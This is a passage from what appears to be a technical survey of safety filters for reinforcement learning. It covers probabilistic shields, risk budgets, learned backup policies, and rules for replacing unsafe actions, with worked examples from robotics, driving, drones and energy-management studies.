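The behaviour of other people is often the largest uncertainty. If another driver might do anything physically possible, the predicted region soon fills the road. Krasowski warns that a badly chosen specification can leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban junction. The traffic experiments avoid this by assuming that other drivers obey the traffic rules. This leaves the agent more actions to choose from, but the guarantee holds only if the other drivers do obey the rules.

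### Choosing a method

The number of state variables and the presence of moving obstacles rule out most methods. The choice among the rest depends on whether there is time to compute before deployment or during each control cycle.

| Method | What the engineer must supply | Work done beforehand | Work at each step | How the cost grows | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | Temporal-logic rule, finite abstraction | Build and solve the game | Look up the state | Exponentially with the number of variables | Small discrete systems and rules that need memory |
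| Theorem proving | Equations of motion, invariant | Prove the formula, extract the monitors | Evaluate a formula | Human effort, and steeply with the number of variables in the proof | Simple physics, or one proof for many machines |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, disturbance bounds | Compute V on a grid | Look up V | Exponentially with dimension, with a limit near four | Few state variables and fixed obstacles |
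| Set-based reachability | Equations of motion, disturbance bounds, safe final set | Optional: invariant set or stored reachable sets | Compute a set and test it | Polynomially with dimension for most shapes | Larger systems and moving obstacles |
| Barrier function | Equations linear in the action, function h | Find h | Check one inequality | Cheap to check, sometimes exponential to construct | Fast control loops and fixed surroundings |
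| Predictive filter | Equations of motion, small safe set M | Find M | Solve an optimisation problem | With the length of the plan and the complexity of the model | Nearly linear systems with time to compute |

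## When only a probability of safety can be given

The hard verification methods described so far need a bound on every disturbance, but engineers often model sensor noise or wind with a bell curve, which gives even enormous deviations a small probability. A filter that had to guarantee safety under all of them might reject every action. The same can happen when other vehicles or robots behave partly at random. A filter can instead guarantee safety with a certain probability, but this requires knowing how likely each outcome is. If these probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn them from experience, and the filter may be wrong while it does.

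### Blocking actions by their risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, start from a Markov decision process that covers only what matters for safety. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from such a model, assigns each action a value val(a). This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes action a now and then always makes the safest choice. The lowest value available in the current state is optval. The filter accepts an action if

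δ · val(a) ≤ optval

The engineer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the filter accepts only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it accepts actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, and at δ = 0 it accepts every action.

The safest action passes this test whatever the value of δ, so the agent always has at least one action available. A fixed limit on risk can block every action, as happens when the limit is 1 per cent and every action in some state carries a risk of 2 per cent.

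Jansen and colleagues computed the risk over ten steps. Over an unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model add up as the horizon grows. They tested the filter on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They learned the ghosts' habits by counting their moves in small mazes. The safety model could leave out the dots, which in one maze reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². For the largest maze, the computation still took about six hours. The results come from 300 training games per maze:

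| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without filter | Games won with filter | Average score without filter | Average score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

A game ends when the agent has collected every dot or a ghost catches it. The ghosts therefore caught the filtered agent in 16 per cent of games in the smallest maze and in every game in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the agent from being encircled. The filter raised the score by delaying capture, but often did not prevent it.

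*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) applies the same inequality without computing all the values beforehand. The method suits agents that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that has to choose a direction at the end of each corridor. While the robot drives down the corridor, the computer works out the risks of the next decision, and it can update them if another robot commits to a route in the meantime. The computing time grows exponentially with the horizon. In a two-player version of the game Snake, it stayed below one second up to 17 steps and reached about three seconds in the worst case at 20. With a horizon of 15 steps, the filtered agent never lost through a collision during learning, although the inequality doesn't guarantee this. After training, it won about 96 per cent of games, compared with 54 per cent for an agent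 without the filter.

### What a relative threshold leaves open

The inequality limits an action's risk only relative to that of the safest action available. If some action carries no risk, the filter accepts only riskless actions for any δ above 0. If the safest action carries a risk of 30 per cent, a filter with δ = 0.5 accepts actions with a risk of up to 60 per cent. The risks are also calculated on the assumption that the agent will make the safest choices from then on, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues point out that a sequence of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability.

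*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that causes a violation with probability 0.1. The third stage carries a risk of 0.1 whatever the agent does, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. Suppose the risk over the whole run must not exceed 0.2, and the filter uses δ = 0.5. In the first stage, the risky action has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Half of that is 0.095, which is below the lowest achievable risk, so the filter accepts the action. The numbers are the same in the second stage, so the filter accepts the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the limit of 0.2 even though the filter accepted each action.

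### How risk accumulates

Small risks add up quickly over a long run. If each step independently carries a risk p, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, this comes to about 63 per cent after 1,000 steps.

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
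| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A controller that decides ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes, and training can take millions. Real steps are seldom independent, because a car that is too close to a wall now will probably still be too close a moment later. But even without independence, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the risks of the single steps. An engineer who wants at most a 5 per cent risk over 1,000 steps can therefore allow a risk of 0.005 per cent per step.

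### A budget for the whole run

Equal shares waste most of the allowance if only a few steps are dangerous. A filter can instead track the risk the agent has already taken. The optimistic shield, one of the filters Heck and colleagues propose, compares each choice with the safest one available. It adds up the differences in risk, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that step, and blocks any choice that would take the total over the budget. In the three-stage example, the budget is 10 percentage points, the limit of 20 minus the unavoidable 10. The first risky action uses 9 points. The second would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the filter blocks it, and the total risk of the run is 19 per cent.

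This account covers only the path the system took, which may not be enough to decide whether to block an action. Suppose the system goes left or right with equal probability, each side offers one harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation, and the limit on the probability of a violation is 50 per cent. A policy that chooses the harmful action on only one side stays within the limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always causes a violation. During a run, the filter can check the agent's choice on only one side. If it allows the harmful action on both sides, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

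Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no filter can both keep every policy within the limit (correctness) and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it (minimum interference). An engineer who accepts some risk in such a system has to give up one of these properties, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues had proved that filters for hard guarantees can have both. The optimistic shield does not guarantee correctness, and in the left-right example it allows the harmful action on both sides. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about every path not taken. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more actions than a filter that tolerates no avoidable risk.

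Heck and colleagues also build a filter between these two. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the agent's proposed choices one at a time, as long as the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In the left-right example, the harmful action becomes available on whichever side the agent tries first and stays blocked on the other. A new choice therefore takes effect only in the next run. Adding choices during a run would break the guarantee, because the filter would then allow the harmful action on the left in runs that go left and on the right in runs that go right.

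Even with a limit on the risk of each run, accidents can add up over training. If the limit is 5 per cent per run, an agent that trains for 1,000 runs may cause up to 50 accidents on average.

### A learned backup policy

All the filters above need to know the transition probabilities. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a filter that can also work when these are unknown. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy only to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. As in a safety game, an automaton tracks the rule. At step t, the filter accepts the task policy's action if the risk of taking it once and then following the backup policy is below a threshold εₜ. Otherwise it carries out an action from the backup policy. The backup policy therefore also defines the safe set.

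The thresholds for all steps must add up to at most ε, the risk allowed for the whole run. They can be equal, at ε/T each for a run of T steps, or form a shrinking series for a run without a fixed end. According to Goodall and Belardinelli's central theorem, the run's risk then stays within ε whatever the task policy does, provided the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε.

This condition is slightly too weak, because the backup policy's actions can also add to the total risk. Suppose a run has two steps, with ε = 5 per cent and a threshold of 2.5 per cent for each step, and the only action available in the first step carries a risk of 4 per cent. The filter rejects this action, but the backup policy has to take it. In the second step, the filter accepts an action with a risk of 2 per cent, although a harmless one is available. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about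 5.9 per cent. The bound holds if the engineer first subtracts the backup policy's risk from ε and divides only the remainder among the steps.

How much protection the filter gives early in training depends on which of three modes it uses. In the exact mode, the transition probabilities are known and the backup policy is computed beforehand, so the guarantee applies from the first step. In the model-based mode, the filter estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. The guarantee then needs a number of visits to every pair of state and action on the order of

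(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/p)

Here H is the horizon within which a danger must show up, ε′ the tolerated error in the risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and p the probability that the estimate fails. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, four actions and p = 0.05, this is about 900 million visits to each state-action pair, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. Dangerous pairs need these visits too, so an agent learning by trial and error would cause many accidents before it met the condition. In the model-free mode, the filter estimates the risk directly, and the theory guarantees only that the estimates become correct in the long run. Until then, the filter may let dangerous actions through, and the replacements come from a backup policy that is still learning.

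In experiments with small, discrete tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli found that RECREG reached the required safety in almost every task, and the exceptions were mainly larger tasks. They averaged the last 100 training episodes over ten runs, so these figures leave out earlier accidents. RECREG's exact mode also earned more reward than ProbShield, a method that divides the risk budget among the possible next states, in all four tasks where they were compared. In one of these tasks, which required 96 per cent safety, RECREG's measured safety was 95.1 per cent, with an error of 0.9 points. A version with neural networks broke the rules less often than similar methods in Seaquest, but the proof would cover it only if the learned model of the game were accurate enough.

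### Testing a policy on many sampled models

RECREG can start with no knowledge of the system, but it is less safe early in training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes enough prior knowledge to make the first episode safe. The engineer supplies a rough model, a bound B on how far the real system can deviate from it, and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound. The random noise must follow a bell curve, so it needs no upper limit.

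The algorithm draws many possible versions of the system from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the safety limit in every version. With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real system, and a small extra margin covers the remaining difference. After each episode, the algorithm uses the new data to correct versions that have become implausible. It addresses safety when choosing the policy before each episode and does not filter individual actions.

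Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2p, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The designer chooses what to add up as the cost of an episode, for example 1 for each collision. If the expected number of collisions in an episode is at most 0.05, the chance of any collision is at most 5 per cent. Collisions are therefore still possible, and the risk accumulates over episodes. They also prove that, after finitely many episodes, the algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

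The number of sampled versions that the proof requires is

M ≥ ln p / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and φ grows as the closest version has to match the real system more exactly. For p = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 versions, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but with fewer the proof no longer applies.

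In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, the algorithm kept within the cost limit throughout training. A variant that tested policies only on the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. The algorithm also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. It started from a policy learned from recorded drives, improved on it, and stayed within the safety limit in three training runs. The car used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem does not cover this result.

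### A critic that learns from falls

For a walking robot, a rough model with a trustworthy error bound is hard to obtain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates from past runs whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. The method labels each recorded moment as safe or unsafe according to what happened afterwards. It uses several such networks and gives most weight to the pessimistic predictions.

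If the predicted safety is too low, the filter shifts the action in the direction that raises it fastest:

a′ = a + g · max(0, c − g·a) / (|g|² + σ²/λ)

Here g is that direction, c is the value that g·a should reach, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ sets how strongly the filter resists falling short of c. Suppose g = 1, λ = 1 and the shortfall is 0.4. The filter shifts the action by the full 0.4 if the networks agree, but by only 0.2 if σ = 1. For a given shortfall, it corrects less when the critic is less certain. This avoids large changes based on a poor estimate, but it also weakens the filter in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most.

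Ju and colleagues offer no safety theorem. At the start of training, the critic has no data on falls and cannot predict them, so the robot has to fall before the filter becomes useful. This matters little in a simulator. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it with random errors in its actions, pushes and uneven terrain. The filtered robot completed more runs than one trained with PPO alone or one with a learned barrier function. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate.

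### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids the period of unsafe learning by separating the policy that acts during training from the one that learns. A behaviour policy, such as an existing controller with some randomness added, collects all the data, and the paper assumes that it never leaves the safe set. The learner estimates which of the behaviour policy's actions earn the most reward, and its training target penalises departures from that policy. It can also learn from a fixed set of safe recordings alone. The method does not rely on a learned safety check that could fail early in training, but training is only as safe as the behaviour policy, which the method does not verify.

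They prove that the training target has exactly one solution and that the best policy under it has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where π_b is the behaviour policy and λ sets how closely the learner must follow it. This does not prove that the learned policy is safe. For the mathematics to work, π_b must give every action a small positive probability, including actions that the real behaviour policy never takes. Suppose that this is 0.25 per cent for a dangerous action, that its Q-value has stayed at 0 because nobody ever tried it, that the safe actions have a Q-value of 1, and that λ = 0.5. The learned policy then picks the dangerous action about once in 3,000 steps. If the agent meets this choice 1,000 times, the chance that it picks the dangerous action at least once is about 29 per cent. Always taking the likeliest action would avoid this particular problem, and so would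 a filter that keeps running after training.

The experiments used two small tasks, crossing a frozen lake with holes and balancing a pole on a cart. On the lake, the learned policy reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy it had learned from. On the pole task, it kept the pole closer to upright than most other methods that earned a similar reward. When the actions were continuous and Lim and colleagues had to estimate the behaviour policy from recordings, the learned policy was too cautious and earned little reward.

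## Choosing what replaces an unsafe action

When a filter with a hard guarantee rejects an agent's proposed action, any admissible replacement will keep the system safe. The choice of replacement still affects how well the machine does its task, how varied the agent's experience is, and how much freedom the agent has at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues describe this choice with a replacement function ψ. If φ(s, a) = 1, the filter carries out the proposed action a. Otherwise, it carries out ψ(s), which must be admissible in state s. Some replacement rules also depend on the rejected action.

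### Random draws and fallbacks

A uniform draw replaces an inadmissible action with a random admissible one, each equally likely. If the policy proposes an inadmissible action with probability p, the draw adds p/|A_φ| to the probability density of each admissible action, where |A_φ| is the size of the admissible set. The agent therefore explores the whole set, which is useful early in training, when it has learned little. Later, the draw is a drawback because it ignores what the agent has learned about which admissible actions are good. It also requires a way to sample uniformly from a set that may have a complicated shape.

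With a fallback, the filter replaces every action it rejects with the output of one controller, such as full braking. This requires knowing only that the fallback action is admissible, so it suits machines that must react quickly. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it is the only feasible option when computing the admissible set takes too long. The agent then experiences the fallback far more often than other admissible actions and learns less about them.

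A fallback can also depend on where the danger is. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, derive it from V(s), the worst-case safety margin of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In discrete time, their rule is

ψ(s) = argmaxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w))

The filter replaces an unsafe action with the one that leaves the largest safety margin after the worst disturbance w. For a car driving straight at a wall, this is always full braking. For a drone, it is climbing near the floor and descending near the ceiling. As in the method of Akametalu and colleagues, the filter takes over only at the border of the safe set, or earlier if measurements cast doubt on the disturbance model. In an experiment, a quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing. When the experimenters switched on a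 fan that the model did not include, the filter moved the drone away from the airflow.

### Staying close to the proposal

Projection carries out the admissible action nearest to the proposal:

ψ(s, a) = argmin dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1

Projection, which picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, suits agents whose proposals are nearly right. If the distance is Euclidean and the constraints are linear in the action, the search is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Projection needs a meaningful distance, which discrete actions often lack, since "left" is not obviously nearer to "stay" than to "right". With several continuous actions, the result depends on the units used for each. A car that must avoid an obstacle will brake if the distance gives more weight to changes in steering, and steer if it gives more weight to changes in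 braking.

The nearest admissible action can be hard to find when the admissible set is curved or split into separate pieces. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, sample candidate actions instead. Their filter sorts the candidates by distance to the proposed action and carries out the nearest one that passes the safety check. If none passes, the machine continues with its previous safe plan. With one admissible sample, the rule is equivalent to a uniform draw, and with more samples it approaches projection. For example, suppose the admissible accelerations run from −4 to 0 m/s² and the agent proposes a positive one. With n admissible samples, the filter carries out −4/(n + 1) m/s² on average, which is −2 for one sample and −0.4 for nine.

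Another possibility is to adjust the rejected action until it becomes safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) use the slope of a collision check to find which change to the action would move the predicted states away from the obstacle. Neither their filter nor that of Shao and colleagues allowed a collision in tests on a small wheeled robot and a quadrotor. With the new filter, the wheeled robot reached the goal in 57 per cent of runs, compared with 52 per cent with the filter of Shao and colleagues, and the quadrotor did so in 76 per cent, compared with 66. The new filter also needed less than a third of the computing time on the quadrotor. The two methods also predict motion differently, so the replacement rule may account for only part of the gain.

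### Masking

Masking removes inadmissible actions from the policy before it chooses. With discrete actions, the masked policy is

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s)

where the sum runs over the admissible actions a′. The formula sets the probability of each inadmissible action to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose a policy moves left with probability 0.5, stays with 0.3 and moves right with 0.2, and moving left is inadmissible. Masking raises staying to 0.6 and moving right to 0.4, which preserves their ratio. Replacement by a uniform draw would give 0.55 and 0.45, and a fallback that always stays would give 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that learns a Q-function instead picks the admissible action with the highest value.

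Masking suits tasks with few discrete actions, because the filter usually checks every action in every state. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent cannot learn properly if the verification method can confirm that only one or two actions are safe, because the agent then has too few actions to compare.

With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over the admissible set, which is easy to compute for an interval and harder for other shapes. Krasowski and colleagues propose a linear formula that maps the policy's whole range onto the admissible range. For the car 12 m from a wall at 8 m/s, the formula would turn a proposal a into a/2 − 2, so even an admissible proposal of −2 would become −3. They apply the formula only when the two ranges have the same centre, which would exclude this case because the car's full range is centred on 0 and its admissible range on −2.

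### What the rules do to the car

In this state, the car can accelerate at −4 to 4 m/s², but only actions from −4 to 0 are admissible. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the controls clip any proposal beyond the car's limits to the nearest limit. About 69 per cent of proposals are then above 0, so the filter must replace them.

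| Rule | Mean executed acceleration (m/s²) | Steps at exactly 0 | Steps with braking harder than 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −0.39 | 69% | 7% |
| Masking | −1.21 | 0% | 20% |
| Uniform draw | −1.77 | 0% | 41% |
| Full braking as fallback | −3.16 | 0% | 76% |

Projection, uniform sampling and full braking leave admissible proposals unchanged, and these proposals contribute −0.39 to the mean. Projection changes all other proposals to 0, which adds nothing. A uniform draw averages −2, which adds 0.69 × (−2) = −1.38, and full braking adds 0.69 × (−4) = −2.77. Masking restricts the normal distribution to the range from −4 to 0. It discards draws below −4 instead of changing them to −4, and the restricted distribution has a mean of −1.21.

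The action distributions differ in shape as well as in mean. Projection concentrates more than two thirds of the agent's experience on a single point at the border of the admissible set, and full braking puts about the same share at the opposite end of the set. A uniform draw spreads that share evenly across the set. Masking preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the admissible actions, so the car brakes gently more often than hard because the policy gives gentle braking a higher probability.

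### One step later

Projection makes the smallest change to the present action, but it can leave the agent with few choices afterwards. From a distance d and speed v, an acceleration a is admissible if the car can still stop after half a second:

(v + 0.5a)²/8 ≤ d − 0.5v − 0.125a

Applying this test to the states the car can reach in one step gives the following ranges. The last column assumes that the policy keeps drawing proposals from the same distribution.

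| Executed now (m/s²) | Admissible at the next step (m/s²) | Proposals rejected at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 only | 99% |
| −1 | −4 to −2.72 | 97% |
| −2 | −4 to −1.44 | 89% |
| −3 | −4 to −0.17 | 72% |
| −4 | −4 to 1.10 | 48% |

If the agent proposes a positive acceleration and the filter projects it to 0, the car coasts for half a second and must then brake fully for two seconds, during which the agent's proposals have no influence. Steady braking at 2.67 m/s² from the start would have stopped the car at the same place in three seconds, without hard braking. Projection does not find this solution because it considers only the distance between the proposed action and its replacement at the current step.

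The same thing happens whenever an agent keeps choosing actions that lead towards danger. Each projection moves the system to or near the border of the admissible set, leaving little room for the next action. A car at the border also has no safety margin if its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, whereas a car that braked earlier may still stop in time.

Full braking leaves more options for later steps, but it can make the ride jerky. Suppose the agent proposes 1 m/s² at every step. The filter first brakes fully, which makes an acceleration of 1 m/s² barely admissible, so the car speeds up again. Half a second later, the filter brakes fully again. A uniform draw usually falls between full braking and projection, though an unlucky draw close to 0 has nearly the same effect as projection.

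### A comparison in an energy system

The choice matters more in some tasks than in others. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, compared three rules in a detailed simulation of a site with a wind turbine, solar panels, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a battery, a heat store and a unit that generates both heat and electricity. The agent set the power of the controllable devices every 15 simulated minutes. The filter required heat production to be within 15 per cent of demand, and lower energy costs earned a higher reward.

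The fallback was a simple priority rule in which the combined heat and power unit covers as much of the demand as it can and the boiler supplies the rest. The second filter repeatedly drew new actions from the agent's policy until one passed the check, which amounts to masking. The third was an existing projection method. Each agent trained for the equivalent of 15 years, and the results are averages over five runs. Performance is relative to a fully trained agent without a filter.

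| Filter | Performance before training | Performance after training | Heat mismatch before training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| Fallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| New draws from the policy | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

Before training, the agent proposes random actions, and the filter rejects most of them. The fallback then runs the site most of the time, so the high initial score comes mostly from the priority rule. Projection starts worst because the safe action nearest to a random proposal almost always runs every device a little, which is rarely economical. As the agent's proposals improve, staying close to them becomes an advantage. Projection overtook the fallback after about ten simulated months and finished slightly ahead.

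Projection's final lead of about one percentage point is weak evidence in its favour, because the filters being compared checked actions against different functions. The projection method used cruder, linear formulas for the devices, which is also why it exceeded the 15 per cent limit at the start. The other two filters used functions learned from historical data, so their guarantee depends on how accurate those functions are.

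Projection also took longer to compute. With random proposals, a simulated step took 0.23 seconds on average and 6.4 seconds at worst using projection, compared with an average of 0.04 seconds using the fallback. These times don't matter for a decision made every 15 minutes, but six seconds would be far too long for a drone.

The two rules can be combined. In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) project the proposal if an admissible action lies within a set distance and use the fallback otherwise. The reasoning is that a small correction probably preserves what the agent intended, but a large one produces an action that nobody chose for a good reason. In a similar simulation, performance before training was 92.4 per cent with the combined rule, up from 86.1 per cent with projection alone. For the car, a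 threshold of 1 m/s² would project the 19 per cent of proposals between 0 and 1 m/s² and replace the 50 per cent above 1 m/s² with full braking. The mean executed acceleration would be −2.39 m/s².

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) describes using this combined rule in a home with a battery and an electric car charger. The filter had to keep the power drawn from the grid below a limit. Its fallback put the battery into its standard mode, in which it stores and supplies the home's own solar power, but did not set how fast to charge the car. Charging at full power could have tripped the main circuit breaker, so the filter ran the safety calculation a second time to find the highest permitted charging power. A fallback that sounds harmless can be unsafe in some states, so it needs the same check as any other action.

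### Acting before the emergency stop

A robot's fallback is often a complete stop. This protects people nearby but wears the machine and loses time, because the robot has to start moving again. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) try to replace the agent's action before such a stop becomes necessary.

Their filter makes several checks while the robot carries out one action. At each check, it asks whether the robot could continue for one more short interval and then still stop safely. If not, the robot carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed. This lets the agent attempt more than a single check at the start would, but an action that begins well may end in an emergency stop halfway through. The new methods therefore add a test at the start, which predicts the whole action followed by a stop. If the predicted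 motion could touch an obstacle, the filter looks for a substitute in one of two ways:

- Proactive replacement draws actions uniformly from the full range until one passes the test, up to a fixed number of attempts.
- Proactive projection looks for a safe target close to the one the agent intended, usually by shortening the planned movement.

If the search fails, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving. The repeated checks continue in every case, so safety does not depend on the search.

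Thumm and colleagues first tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to a goal or presses buttons among obstacles. They trained each agent for 2 million steps with each of ten random seeds. Proactive projection greatly reduced emergency stops but slightly lowered the return. Proactive replacement was less effective because its random draws often contained no action that passed. The filter received the exact positions of the obstacles, which a real robot would have to measure, while the agent had only simulated distance sensors.

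In the second task, run with five seeds and 1 million steps, a six-joint robot arm reached for a target near a moving person. Both methods cut the number of emergency stops by a factor of ten. Proactive replacement did so without reducing performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. The two methods ranked in the opposite order in the first task, which suggests that random draws work well where many actions are admissible and that a directed search is better in crowded surroundings. Thumm and colleagues also ran the trained agents on a real arm, where both methods produced smoother movements and fewer stops.

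### Choosing a substitute by its consequences

None of these rules accounts for how useful the substitute will be for the agent's task. To address this, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions and carry out the highest-ranked safe one. This works only if the agent's ranking is still valid. For example, an agent that learned its route before someone put up a wall will rank all actions by how well they follow the old route.

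Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a short simulation. Their agent uses Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that learns from a model of the environment as well as from real steps. The filter works as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's preferred actions are safe for the next N steps. If they are, the agent carries on.
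2. Otherwise, the filter copies the Q-values of all states within reach.
3. It simulates many steps from these states, corrects every unsafe action in the simulation, and updates the copied values with the results.
4. The agent chooses its next action by the updated copy, and a final check ensures that this action is safe.

The copied values therefore account for future corrections. An action that leads towards a wall loses value because the simulated agent makes no progress there. Jin and colleagues argue that the copy converges to the best values for a filtered agent if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state and nothing in the environment changes.

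They tested the method on grids of 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells, which differed from those the agent had trained on. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned path. In the other, a gate that had always been open stayed closed until the third step. They compared the method with a filter that replaces unsafe actions with stopping, and with an agent retrained in the new environment. Path lengths are averages over several starting cells, expressed as multiples of the shortest possible path.

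| Method | Path length, new obstacles | Time per step (s) | Path length, closed gate | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when unsafe | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Retrained agent | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Simulation, N = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Simulation, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Simulation, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

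The agent with the stopping filter stayed safe but stood in front of the new obstacles forever, because its policy kept proposing the blocked path and stopping did not change the situation. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way round. At the gate, however, stopping happened to be the best choice because the gate opened soon afterwards. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, the longer route would have been better, but the stopping filter would have kept the agent waiting.

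The simulated look-ahead takes time, and a random element that Jin and colleagues added to help the agent escape loops makes the paths slightly longer than necessary. Moving obstacles are a bigger problem. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either grid. A filter with a hard guarantee would have to avoid all of them, leaving few actions to simulate and choose from.

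### Rejecting fewer actions

The choice of substitute matters less if the filter seldom rejects an action. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) reduced rejections during real drone flights by changing the assumed disturbances. A small quadrotor flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air pushed down by its rotors bounced back from the walls. When the filter rejected the learned controller's action, it substituted the output of a linear quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller.

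One version of the filter always assumed the worst disturbance. The other predicted the disturbance from recent measurements and allowed for three standard deviations either side of the predicted mean. The drone made five flights with each version. Hadjiloizou and colleagues divided the canyon into cells two centimetres wide and calculated the share of safe actions in each. The filter accepted 25 per cent of actions with the fixed worst case and 63 per cent with the learned prediction, averaged over the cells that the drone visited. The learner skips its update whenever the filter intervenes, so it could learn from many more steps with the learned prediction.

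The wider choice comes with a weaker guarantee. If the disturbances follow the predicted normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside the bound of three standard deviations. At 50 control steps per second, independent disturbances would exceed this bound every seven or eight seconds on average. Most of these cases would be harmless because a slightly stronger gust rarely causes a crash, but a proof that assumes disturbances stay within the bound does not cover them. Hadjiloizou and colleagues state that the method does not handle sudden disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone. They also designed the replacement controller without accounting for disturbances, so its actions were not proved safe in the canyon.

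The experiment measured how often the filter accepted an action, but did not establish whether the extra freedom produces a better policy. The learner was trained to imitate the replacement controller rather than to earn a reward, so it had little chance to discover anything the controller did not already do.

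## Drawing samples from the admissible actions

To replace an unsafe action with a random admissible one, the filter must be able to sample such an action in time. Masking requires this at every step. Sampling is trivial with three discrete actions, but with six coupled motors it can take up most of the training time. A random number generator supplies numbers that are uniform between 0 and 1 or normally distributed, and a sampler has to turn them into admissible actions that follow the intended distribution.

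### Discrete actions

With finitely many actions, the filter can list the whole admissible set:

1. Apply the safety function φ to every action and keep those that pass.
2. For a uniform draw, pick a random entry from the list. To follow the policy's preferences, draw with the masked policy's probabilities instead.

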